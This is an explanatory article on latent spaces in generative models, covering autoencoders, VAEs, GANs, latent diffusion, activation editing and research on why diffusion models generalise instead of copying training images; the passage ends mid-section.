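# Learned latent representations and the control of generative models

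## What is a latent space, and what does it mean to edit one?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, sound, video or text resembling the examples in its training data. Between input and output, the network represents what it is producing as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its latent space is the space of all such vectors. Each point stands for a possible output or an intermediate step in producing one. If training has gone well, nearby points give similar outputs. A person can then make a latent edit, which means changing an output by moving its point, for example to make a face smile or a paragraph more polite.

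Engineers choose how many numbers a latent vector has, but training determines how the model uses them, so people can only find out after training whether a direction in the space matches a property they can name. The term "latent space" also covers several kinds of vectors: the compressed codes that an autoencoder makes from data, the random codes that a generative adversarial network takes as input, and the activations that any network computes at its inner layers. The same formula describes an edit in all of them, but an edit is more likely to work in some than in others.

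### Compressing data into a space

An image 600 pixels high and 1,000 wide, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 1.8 million numbers. *Latent Spaces, Neural network architectures* (Holderrieth and Shprints, 2026) uses this example to introduce its case for working in a smaller space. Most settings of those numbers look like static. In a real photograph, neighbouring pixels have nearly the same values, and photographs occupy only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images. Representation learning means finding, from examples alone, a description of the data that makes this region easier to work with.

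The University of Maryland's *Latent Generative Models* explains latent spaces with the Swiss roll, a toy dataset whose points lie along a spiral. Two points on neighbouring turns of the spiral are close together, but the midpoint between them falls in a gap with no data. A network that unrolls the spiral into a strip removes this problem, because the midpoint between any two points on the strip is also a valid point.

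The usual tool for learning a latent space is an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder E maps a data point x to a latent vector z = E(x), and the decoder D maps z back to a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖², the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Because z holds far fewer numbers than x, the encoder has to drop redundant information. The word "latent" comes from statistics, where it describes a variable that is in the model but not in the dataset. Dieleman's *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) notes that the meaning has drifted, and that today's latents don't represent a hidden physical quantity and are often just a fixed function of the input.

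An autoencoder can reconstruct its training images well and still have a latent space that is useless for generating new ones. For example, an encoder could number the training images 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the decoder could look up the image for each number. The reconstruction error would be zero, but the point 2.5 would not correspond to any image. Real autoencoders are less extreme, but, as Holderrieth and Shprints stress, the reconstruction loss does not constrain where the codes lie, so there can be holes between them. A point sampled from a hole decodes to a meaningless image, and an edit that crosses a hole fails in the same way.

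### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) dealt with the holes by making the encoder noisy and penalizing it when its output strays from a simple prior distribution p(z), normally a standard Gaussian. The paper's variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that data arise by drawing z from this prior and then drawing x from a distribution p(x | z) that the decoder computes. Ideally, one would train the decoder to make the real data as probable as possible under this model. But the probability of a single image is an integral over every z that might have produced it, and that integral is intractable when the decoder is a neural network.

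So the encoder supplies a guess. For each image it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate, which together define a small Gaussian cloud q(z | x) of codes that could have produced the image. Training then maximises a quantity that never exceeds the true log-probability:

log p(x) ≥ E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The first term on the right measures reconstruction, or how probable the original image is when a z drawn from the cloud is decoded. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, in this case the image's cloud from the prior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the two sides of the inequality is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's guess and the exact answer. Raising the right-hand side therefore improves both the decoder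 and the encoder's guess.

For Gaussian clouds the KL term has a simple form. Each latent coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A cloud of normal width centred at μ = 3 costs 4.5. A cloud at the centre that has shrunk to σ = 0.1 costs about 1.8. Put the shrunken cloud at μ = 3 and the cost is about 6.3. An encoder that gave every image its own distant pinpoint, as in the numbering scheme above, would run up a large penalty on every image.

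The noise and the KL term together make the latent space smooth. Because of the noise, the decoder has to reconstruct an image from any point in that image's cloud, so it learns to keep the picture intact when z changes slightly. The KL term keeps the clouds wide and pulls them all towards the origin, where they overlap. In an overlap, the decoder receives the same z for several different images, and the output with the smallest average error is in between them. Packing the clouds around the origin also leaves few holes in the region that the prior covers, so a random draw from the prior usually lands near points the decoder was trained on. Kingma and Welling illustrated this by training models with only two latent coordinates and decoding a regular grid of points, which produced maps of handwritten digits and of faces.

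In each training step, the encoder computes μ and σ, the software draws a random ε from a standard Gaussian and sets z = μ + σε, and the decoder reconstructs the input from z. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce the total loss. Writing z this way (the "reparameterisation trick") leaves all the randomness in ε, so the error signal can pass back through μ and σ to the encoder.

The reconstruction and KL terms conflict, and current practice favours reconstruction almost entirely. The 2026 lecture notes for MIT's course on diffusion models multiply the KL term by a weight β. When β is large, reconstructions suffer, and in the worst case the encoder ignores its input and outputs the same standard Gaussian for every image. Modern autoencoders use a β far below 1. *Generative modelling in latent space* describes the common belief that such a weak term makes the latents Gaussian as "magical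 thinking", and argues that the term mostly suppresses outliers and limits the scale. The smoothness argument therefore holds for a VAE with the KL term near full strength, but only loosely for the autoencoders in today's image generators.

### The random code of a GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. Engineers fix a simple distribution in advance, draw a random vector z from it, and feed z to a network, the generator G, which outputs an image. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained G against a second network, the discriminator D, which receives real and generated images and outputs the probability that an image is real. They compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police. In symbols, D tries to raise and G to lower the value

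E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

and training alternates between the two. In the ideal case the contest ends with generated images distributed exactly like real ones and D stuck at ½. The gain, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, is that an intractable problem of estimating probabilities becomes an ordinary classification task. Goodfellow and colleagues described z as input noise; by the time of the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) the accepted name for its home was "latent space". The noise had turned out to have structure: when the 2014 team moved z in a straight line between two codes, the output passed from one handwritten digit to another. Training can also go wrong, with G sending many different values of z to the same image.

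A GAN has no encoder to compute the z of an existing photograph directly, so editing the photograph requires searching for its z. Some GANs, including StyleGAN, also pass z through a small network into an intermediate latent space before generating the image.

### Latent diffusion: compress, then denoise

Diffusion models generate by removing noise. In training, a random amount of Gaussian noise is mixed into a clean example, and a network learns to predict that noise. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, subtracting a little noise each time. This takes a lot of computation on raw pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues estimated that training the strongest pixel-based models would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, with much of that time going to detail that no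 viewer would notice.

Their remedy has two stages. In the first they trained an autoencoder, using a loss that compares images by perceptual features as well as a GAN-style discriminator to keep textures sharp, plus either a slight KL penalty or a step that rounds latents to entries in a codebook. Then they froze the autoencoder, encoded the training images, and trained a diffusion model on the latents alone. The second-stage loss is

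E[ ‖ε − εθ(zₜ, t)‖² ]

where ε is the noise that went in, zₜ is the latent after t steps' worth of noise, and εθ is the network's prediction of ε. To generate an image, the model denoises a random latent and the decoder runs once at the end.

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that grew out of this work, turns an image of 3 × 256 × 256 numbers into a latent of 4 × 32 × 32. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, or 48 times fewer. Rombach and colleagues tested how far to compress by shrinking the height and width by factors from 1 (plain pixels) to 32, using the same hardware and number of training steps for each. They scored the results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones; lower is better. Factors of 4 and 8 worked best. After two million steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the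 pixel model. At a factor of 32, quality stopped improving early because the autoencoder had discarded too much information. According to MIT's notes, nearly all leading image and video generators now use this two-stage design.

A traditional VAE compresses a whole image into one vector, and single coordinates or directions in it can correspond to high-level properties. Stable Diffusion's latent is instead a grid in which each cell describes a small patch of the image. *Generative modelling in latent space* calls such latents "advanced pixels", and animals are still recognisable when the latents are displayed as colours. Adding one fixed vector to every cell is therefore closer to applying a colour filter than to making a person in the image look older. It is easier to change what the picture depicts by editing the activations of the denoising network.

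### The activations inside a network

Every layer of a network turns its input into a vector, the layer's activation, and the set of values that vector can take is also a latent space. This space has whatever structure helped the network with its task. It has no prior to sample from and no loss term to organize it.

In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, this space has a convenient structure. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running vector the residual stream. After ℓ layers it is simply a sum,

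h = e + w₁ + w₂ + … + wℓ

where e is the token's starting vector, its embedding, and each w is what one layer has added. A layer reads the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

That additive design makes editing activations plausible. A vector that a researcher adds from outside has the same form as one more w, and later layers read it along with everything else. Information in the stream also persists until a layer removes it, so the edit can last. The individual coordinates need not mean anything. Rotating the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would give a model with identical behaviour, so it makes more sense to look for directions than for coordinates. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives an example from two language models, in which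 layers write certain features into small subspaces of the stream for later layers to read. In GPT-2, one of these subspaces has just three dimensions, and researchers could adjust the activations within it by hand.

### The edit, worked through

In any of these spaces an edit is one line of arithmetic:

z′ = z + a·n

Here z is the starting point, n is the direction, and the number a is the edit strength. The rest of the network then runs as usual from z′. A negative a moves z in the opposite direction, and a = 0 leaves it unchanged. Finding n is the hard part. The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average latent of examples that lack the property from the average latent of examples that have it.

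Take six made-up faces in a latent space of three dimensions.

| | Latent points | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), (3.0, 0.0, 1.0), (2.5, 2.0, 0.0) | (2.5, 1.0, 0.5) |
| Not smiling | (0.5, 1.0, 0.0), (1.0, 0.0, 0.5), (0.0, 0.5, 1.0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The direction is n = (2.5, 1.0, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) = (2.0, 0.5, 0.0). Now take a seventh face, unsmiling, at z = (0.2, 1.0, 0.8), and edit it at two strengths:

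- a = 0.5 gives z′ = (0.2 + 1.0, 1.0 + 0.25, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.25, 0.8)
- a = 2 gives z′ = (0.2 + 4.0, 1.0 + 1.0, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.0, 0.8)

The gentle edit puts the first coordinate between the two group averages, so the face will probably have something like a half-smile. The strong edit raises it to 4.2, though no face in the sample went above 3.0. The decoder may not have been trained on any points like that, so the picture may well be distorted. The third coordinate stays the same, as it should.

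Suppose the second coordinate tracks hair length. The smiling faces in this tiny sample happened to have longer hair, so the subtraction captured that difference, and adding a smile also lengthens the hair a little. A space is disentangled if smile and hair have separate directions, but even then a lopsided sample can produce an n that mixes the two.

Edit strengths from different studies are seldom comparable. The n above has length √(2.0² + 0.5²) ≈ 2.06, but some researchers first rescale n to length 1. They would need a ≈ 2.06 to produce the same change in the picture that a = 1 produces here.

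### How much does a step change the output?

Two steps of equal length in latent space can have very unequal effects. The standard way to measure this uses the Jacobian J of the generator, the table of its partial derivatives at a point: one row for each output number, one column for each latent coordinate. For a small step v,

G(z + v) ≈ G(z) + Jv

so Jv is approximately the change in the output, and its squared length ‖Jv‖² is a single number for how big that change is.

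For example, a toy generator with two latent coordinates and three "pixels" could be G(z₁, z₂) = (3z₁, 2z₁², ½z₂). At the point (1, 0), its Jacobian J has rows (3, 0), (4, 0) and (0, ½). A step v of 0.1 along the first coordinate gives Jv = (0.3, 0.4, 0), which has squared length 0.25. The same step along the second coordinate gives Jv = (0, 0, 0.05), which has squared length 0.0025. This is a hundred times smaller, so a viewer would notice the first step much more easily.

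The measure depends on the starting point. At (0, 0) the same step along the first coordinate scores 0.09 instead of 0.25, because the second pixel has zero slope there. The measure is also accurate only for small steps. At (1, 0) it predicts 0.25 for a step of 0.1, where the true value is about 0.27, but it predicts 25 for a step of 1, where the true value is 45. Since the predicted value grows with the square of the edit strength a, doubling a should quadruple the change. A large departure from that is a sign that the edit has left the region where the linear approximation holds.

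For a real generator with 512 latent coordinates and a 256 × 256 colour image, J has about 100 million entries. Researchers rarely need all of them, because they can estimate Jv from the difference between the generator's outputs at two nearby points. A more serious limit is that ‖Jv‖² measures change in pixel values, not change in meaning. A slight change in overall brightness may give a larger value than a smile, which changes only a few hundred pixels around the mouth.

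### Splitting an activation into parts

Difference of means needs labelled examples of a property that somebody has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without labels. It is a small network, trained on a large collection of activations from a bigger one, and it rewrites each activation h as

h ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ, with every fᵢ ≥ 0 and nearly all of them 0

An activation is a fixed offset b plus a few directions dᵢ, each scaled by an amount fᵢ. The directions come from a learned dictionary that is the same for every input, and only the amounts depend on the input. One activation might be b plus 4.0 times entry 17 and 1.5 times entry 902, with none of the thousands of other entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. If entry 17 proves to be active only on text about legal contracts, for example, a researcher can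 set n = d₁₇ and edit along it.

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which narrows its input, this one typically widens it, with many more dictionary entries than h has coordinates. The extra entries are meant to separate features that may have to share coordinates because the residual stream carries more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer transformer contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

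### Prompts, conditioning, guidance and fine-tuning

There are several better-known ways to control a generator than editing its latent vectors. One is prompting, which changes the model's input and so changes its internal vectors only indirectly. Prompting requires no access to the model's internals, but it can control only what words can express and what the model has learned to act on. It is poorly suited to precise adjustments, such as increasing a smile by 15 per cent.

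Prompts control an image model through conditioning. Rombach and colleagues passed the text through its own encoder and fed the result into layers of the denoising network through attention. They trained the encoder and the network together on images paired with captions. Because this control is learned during training, a property missing from the captions gets no control of its own. A latent direction for a property can instead be found after the model is trained, using a few dozen examples.

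Guidance strengthens conditioning at the moment of generation. In its common "classifier-free" form, the model predicts the noise twice at each step, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(without) + s·( ε(with) − ε(without) )

Guidance with s = 1.5 improved the FID of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63. Its formula resembles the latent edit z + a·n in that both multiply a difference by a strength. But guidance computes a new difference at every step for every image and can only push towards what the prompt already describes, while a latent edit normally reuses one fixed n.

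Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. In the same work, half an epoch of extra training at a higher resolution improved the FID of a model that fills in missing parts of images from 2.40 to 1.50. Fine-tuning affects every later output, and undoing it requires restoring the old weights. A latent edit leaves the weights unchanged, and the user can vary its strength from one output to the next. However, latent editing requires being able to read and change the vectors inside the running model, which a company that sells its model only through a text box does not allow.

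## Why can a generator produce things it was never shown?

A diffusion model that exactly minimized its training loss could generate only its training images. Real diffusion models mostly generate new images, so they must miss that minimum, yet their results are still plausible. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute this to how a network stores its data, others to the small patch of image that each output pixel depends on, and others to the patterns that a network breaks an image into.

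### The denoiser that only copies

Predicting the noise in an image and predicting the clean image are the same task, because subtracting the noise from the input leaves the image. Suppose the training images are x₁, …, xₙ and the network receives y = x + σε, where x is one of them, ε is standard Gaussian noise and σ sets the amount. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is

D(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

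Each weight wᵢ is the probability that y started out as xᵢ. This function is the empirical denoiser, and computing it requires only the training set, not a neural network.

For a dataset of two one-pixel images, −1 and +1, the formula reduces to D(y) = tanh(y/σ²). At y = 0.2 and σ = 1, the weights are 0.60 for +1 and 0.40 for −1, so the guess is 0.20. At σ = 0.5 and the same y, the weight for +1 is 0.83 and the guess rises to 0.66. At σ = 0.2, the weight is above 0.9999 and the guess is almost 1. Generation lowers σ step by step and moves y towards the guess each time, which increases the larger weight further. Every positive starting point therefore ends at +1 and every negative one at −1, even if 0.3 would also have been a good image.

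*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the same feedback for real images and concludes that any originality in a diffusion model comes from its failure to learn this ideal solution. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fit every training label and still do well on new pictures. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) therefore splits generalisation into two requirements: novelty, meaning that the samples are not copies, and fidelity, meaning that they match the true distribution. A model that outputs only static meets the first requirement but not the second.

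### From copies to new faces

Researchers can measure how much training data a generator needs to get past copying. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. The two networks in each pair trained on non-overlapping sets of celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, then generated images from the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, they produced near-copies of their own training faces. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of training faces. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, which resembled nothing in either training set.

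The networks shared no training images, so their agreement must come from the statistics of faces in general and from the networks' inductive biases. An inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others.

Training time also affects whether a model copies. Marion and Wu cite two independent findings that the number of training steps before copying begins grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, so training on a large dataset normally stops long before copying starts. In their own runs on up to 16,384 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, copying began later with more data and earlier with larger networks. They think the question of why large models don't copy is mostly settled, but what a model learns before copying begins is still an open question.

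However, stopping training early may not remove the influence of individual images. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives evidence from two models trained on disjoint sets of faces. The models began to diverge, each towards its own training images, before the test loss of either had started to rise. A rising test loss is the usual warning of overfitting, so waiting for it would have been too late to prevent this divergence.

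### Spiky and balanced representations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, worked out what a very small denoiser stores in its weights. Their denoising autoencoder has two layers:

f(y) = W₂ h(y), with h(y) = [W₁ᵀy]₊

Each column of W₁ is a template the size of an image. The network takes the dot product of the input with every template, and the brackets (a ReLU) turn negative results into zero. The resulting list h(y) is the activation, or representation. The network then adds up the output templates in W₂, each weighted by its entry in h(y). Training minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights.

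The main theorem assumes that the training data form tight clusters whose averages point away from one another, with negative dot products. The loss then has a local minimum at which W₁ and W₂ are equal and their columns fall into blocks, one per cluster. Each block contains the main directions of its cluster, which are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix XₖXₖᵀ built from the cluster's images. The solution also includes a correction that shrinks rapidly as the noise becomes small compared with the gaps between clusters.

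If there are at least as many templates as training images, each image can form its own cluster, with a template equal to the image times a constant. For example, with three training points, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the noisy input (0.9, 0.1), the dot products are about 0.90, −0.36 and −0.54. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the representation is (0.9, 0, 0) up to the constant, a single spike. At σ = 0.2 the output is about (0.87, 0), which is the first training point scaled down slightly.

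With far fewer templates than images, and many images per cluster, the network can't store them individually. The best a block can then do is approximate

S(S + σ²I)⁻¹

where S combines the mean and covariance of the cluster. This is the form of a Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser for data with known statistics. Along a direction where the images have mean square s, it keeps a fraction s/(s + σ²) of the input. At σ = 0.2, a direction with s = 1 keeps 96 per cent and one with s = 0.01 keeps 20 per cent. An input now activates several templates at once, so its representation is balanced instead of spiky. Networks that train on different samples from one cluster also estimate nearly the same S, which would explain why the pairs in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment converged.

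Real datasets are uneven, and large web collections contain many duplicates. In a third result, which covers such data, the same network stores a cluster of one repeated image as a single template and learns generalising blocks for well-sampled clusters. Whether the model copies therefore depends on which part of the data a sample comes from.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two extremes on CelebA at σ = 0.2 and displayed the columns of W₁ as pictures. With 5 training faces, the columns were those faces. With 10,000, they showed statistical patterns of the whole set. The group then looked for the same contrast in three much larger models: EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10; DiT, a diffusion transformer trained on part of the ImageNet photo collection; and Stable Diffusion 1.4. In all three, memorised samples produced a few very large activations, while new samples produced more even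 ones.

### Detecting and editing memorised images

This contrast provides a simple way to detect copies, which is to measure the standard deviation of a middle layer's activations. A high value means the representation is spiky and the sample is probably a copy. The method needs no prompt. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random memorised sample above a random new one, and by the share of memorised samples it catches when it wrongly flags 1 per cent of new ones.

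| Model | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC of the best earlier prompt-free method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 0.956 |
| DiT | 0.995 | 91.2% | 0.971 |
| EDM | 0.998 | 98.4% | 0.713 |

On Stable Diffusion, an earlier method that uses the prompt did almost as well (0.986), though it took twice as long. The test sets were half memorised and half new, which makes any detector look more reliable than it would be if copies were rare. If only one output in 1,000 were a copy, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every copy caught.

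The same study edited images in Stable Diffusion by adding the average activation of a target style to a middle layer. New samples took on the style gradually as the edit strength rose, while memorised ones barely changed until the strength reached some threshold, then changed abruptly. The theory predicts this, because a spike representing one stored image has no neighbouring values that represent variations of it. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the detector because it consists of example images without a score.

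### Locality and translation equivariance

In a convolutional network, each output pixel depends only on a limited patch of the input (locality), and the same weights apply everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output (translation equivariance). Each property is incompatible with the empirical denoiser, which compares whole images. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser possible under these two constraints.

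Under locality alone, it is still a weighted average of training images, but every pixel q has its own weights:

D(y)(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ(q) xᵢ(q)

where wᵢ(q) depends only on how well the patch around q matches the same patch in xᵢ. Distant pixels can therefore settle on different training images, and the result is a mosaic. Equivariance adds patches from any position in the training images. Without locality, it would yield only shifted copies.

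The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The local denoiser can generate any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre pixel, but stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three match. The number of allowed images grows exponentially with image size, even though the training set has only two images.

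To compare this with real networks, Kamb and Ganguli measured how the patch size shrinks during generation, put those sizes into the formula, and gave the formula and the trained network the same starting noise. On four small datasets, the formula explained a median of 94 to 96 per cent of the variation in the output pixels (r²) for the best-matching architecture. It also reproduced characteristic mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation the patches are less than about five pixels wide, too small to show how many legs the picture already has.

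The agreement was weaker for a network with attention layers, which let any part of an image influence any other. For this network, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical denoiser. Many of the network's images resembled the mosaic but had a coherent object where the formula produced fragments.

### Geometry-adaptive bases

Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain their converging networks by the patterns that a denoiser keeps. They took the denoiser's Jacobian at a noisy image and split it into eigenvectors eₖ and eigenvalues λₖ. For their networks, which have no additive constants, the output is approximately

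f(y) = Σₖ λₖ ⟨y, eₖ⟩ eₖ

The network measures how much of each pattern eₖ the image contains and shrinks that amount by the factor λₖ. The patterns are ripples that run along the image's contours and across its smooth regions, and the network shrinks finer ripples more. The patterns are called geometry-adaptive harmonic bases because they depend on the input image.

If networks are biased towards such patterns, they should do well on images that suit those patterns and badly on others. On artificial images with smooth regions and smooth contours, for which such patterns are close to optimal in theory, the U-Nets came close to the best possible error. A second dataset contained images of disks that varied in only five ways: the disk's two coordinates, its size, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns, but the networks kept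 extra ripples and left noise in the image. Performance also fell substantially when the pixels of every face image were scrambled in the same way.

Transformers complicate this account. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found no ripples in a DiT, though when data were scarce the DiT generalised better than a U-Net that used the same amount of compute. As the number of training images rose from 10 to 100,000, the DiT's attention concentrated on nearby positions. Forcing early layers to attend locally reduced the gap between training and test error and improved image quality at 10,000 images, but generally not at 100,000. The later version, *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization in Diffusion Transformers*, makes the weaker claim that the eigenvector method cannot reveal a transformer's biases because the network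 is too nonlinear. However, *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) used a different method to examine the geometry of networks and also found harmonic structure in U-Nets but not in DiTs, so the ripples are probably specific to convolutional networks.

### Does locality come from the network or the data?

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a network is local because pixels in photographs correlate mainly with their neighbours. A Wiener filter has no convolutions but shows much the same local pattern as a trained network. On centred faces, where one eye predicts the other, both the filter and the network become non-local. Lukoianov and colleagues also altered the pixel statistics of a training set too slightly to see, and the network learned whatever pattern of dependence they had introduced.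 The experiment is strong evidence that data can produce locality, and it brings their account close to that of Zhang and colleagues, whose generalising blocks are Wiener filters, one for each cluster.

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, tested whether data statistics are enough to explain what a model generates. They trained variants of one U-Net on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated from the same noise. The standard version, with three pooling layers (the stages that shrink the image), produced new and fairly realistic faces. Four pooling layers produced mostly copies, and two produced badly distorted faces. Using fewer channels blurred the faces, though each output pixel could still depend on the same area of the input. Neither the data nor the size of that area can explain all of these differences. However, Kadkhodaie and colleagues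 saw copying begin to decline at about 1,000 faces, so small changes to the network may matter more at that size than with 100,000.

With more data, architecture seems to matter less. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) found a local bias shared across a variety of architectures. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026) compares the formulas most directly. It measured how well each formula predicted the images that one trained network generated from 1,000 starting noises. A second trained network, with a different architecture, served as the benchmark. The table gives r², which is negative when a prediction is worse than guessing the average.

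| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | Human faces | Animal faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical denoiser | −0.14 | 0.06 | −0.23 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Local patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Local and equivariant (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Patches from data statistics (Lukoianov and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Patches tuned to imitate a trained network | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
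| Second trained network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

None of the formulas comes near the second network, so the two networks share something that all the formulas miss. A plain Wiener filter, which treats the whole dataset as one Gaussian, beats every untuned patch formula in the table by this measure. By mean squared error, however, the patches from data statistics do better than the filter on CIFAR-10 and human faces. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) calls a formula with data-derived locality the most accurate so far, but the comparison doesn't support that for animal faces.

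Equivariance is a weaker explanation than locality in these tests. When Niedoba and colleagues added shifted copies of the training images to a patch formula, its predictions improved at low noise but not consistently at higher noise. Adding mirror images improved predictions at all noise levels. Transformers and U-Nets with attention are not translation equivariant either, yet they generate similar images. Equivariance therefore looks like a feature of small convolutional networks, while locality is more general and has at least two sources.

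### From two layers to large models

Another group, Levine and Weiss, tested one prediction of the two-layer theory, and it held. They trained three fully connected networks on 1,000 faces, with hidden layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 units. The 1,000-unit network copied its training set, and the two narrower ones did not. Zhang and colleagues also checked the Jacobian for Stable Diffusion and EDM. The stored image dominated the Jacobian near memorised samples, whereas the Jacobian reflected local statistics near new samples, as in the small network.

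The theory describes minima of the loss, but not how long training takes to reach them. Marion and Wu point out that standard networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data, so by Zhang and colleagues' account they should copy it. If Marion and Wu are right, large models generalise because training stops early, and the small network's shortage of templates is at best an analogy. A study that tracked a large model's activations from early training until copying began could show whether its representations start out balanced and then turn spiky.

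The proofs also cover only one noise level at a time, and they show that a suitable minimum exists, but not that training finds it. They require cluster averages that all point away from one another, and a space of d dimensions can have at most d + 1 such directions. Zhang and colleagues report similar behaviour when this assumption fails. A more serious limitation is that the proofs use a network without convolutions or attention, so they cannot explain why adding one pooling layer made a model produce copies instead of new faces.

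*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) still lists smoothness, linearity, low dimensionality, adaptive bases, early training and architecture as candidate explanations. Results for images may also not carry over to other data. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the locality and equivariance theory to data made of tokens. The extension works for models whose noise replaces tokens with random ones, but locality and equivariance were not enough for models that blank tokens out, which needed further assumptions about architecture and training.

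## What makes a latent space easy to generate in?

Engineers normally train the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model before the diffusion model itself. For years they judged it by how accurately it reproduced its input, which turned out to be a poor guide to the quality of the generated images. Diffusion models do badly in the latent spaces of some very accurate autoencoders, and they do well on features from networks not designed to reproduce images. Researchers use the term "diffusability" for how easily a diffusion model can learn the distribution of the latents.

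### Scoring reconstruction and generation

Researchers score both stages by FID. They pass two sets of images through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and record the activations of a late layer. They then summarise each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its activations, as if these followed a Gaussian, and compute

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8 across the generated ones, the FID is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

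Reconstruction FID (rFID) compares real images with their own reconstructions, so it tests the autoencoder alone. Generation FID (gFID) compares real images with images decoded from latents that the diffusion model produced, so it tests both networks together.

FID compares whole sets of images, so a low rFID doesn't guarantee that each reconstruction resembles its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures that resemblance pixel by pixel, and higher is better. Small differences in FID also mean little, because the way images are sampled can change the score. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that generating exactly 50 images per class, instead of picking classes at random, lowers gFID by about 0.1. Shutkin, Parkhomenko and colleagues (2026) report in *KVAE* that human annotators preferred images made with one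 of their autoencoders even though it scored worse on the automatic metrics.

### Why better reconstruction can hurt

In *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models of two sizes in the latent spaces of 13 public autoencoders. The correlation between reconstruction FID (rFID) and generation FID (gFID) was close to zero (−0.04 to −0.15). PSNR correlated strongly with gFID (about 0.8), meaning that autoencoders that reproduced pixels more accurately tended to give worse generated images.

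Their explanation starts with an autoencoder that has only two training images and a fixed amount of noise on each code. The decoder makes the fewest mistakes when the two codes are far apart, because it can always tell which image a noisy code came from. But a diffusion model produces new images partly by generating codes that fall between those of the training images, and codes in the wide gap between these two don't decode to anything sensible. If the codes overlap, the points in between are usable, but the decoder sometimes confuses the two images.

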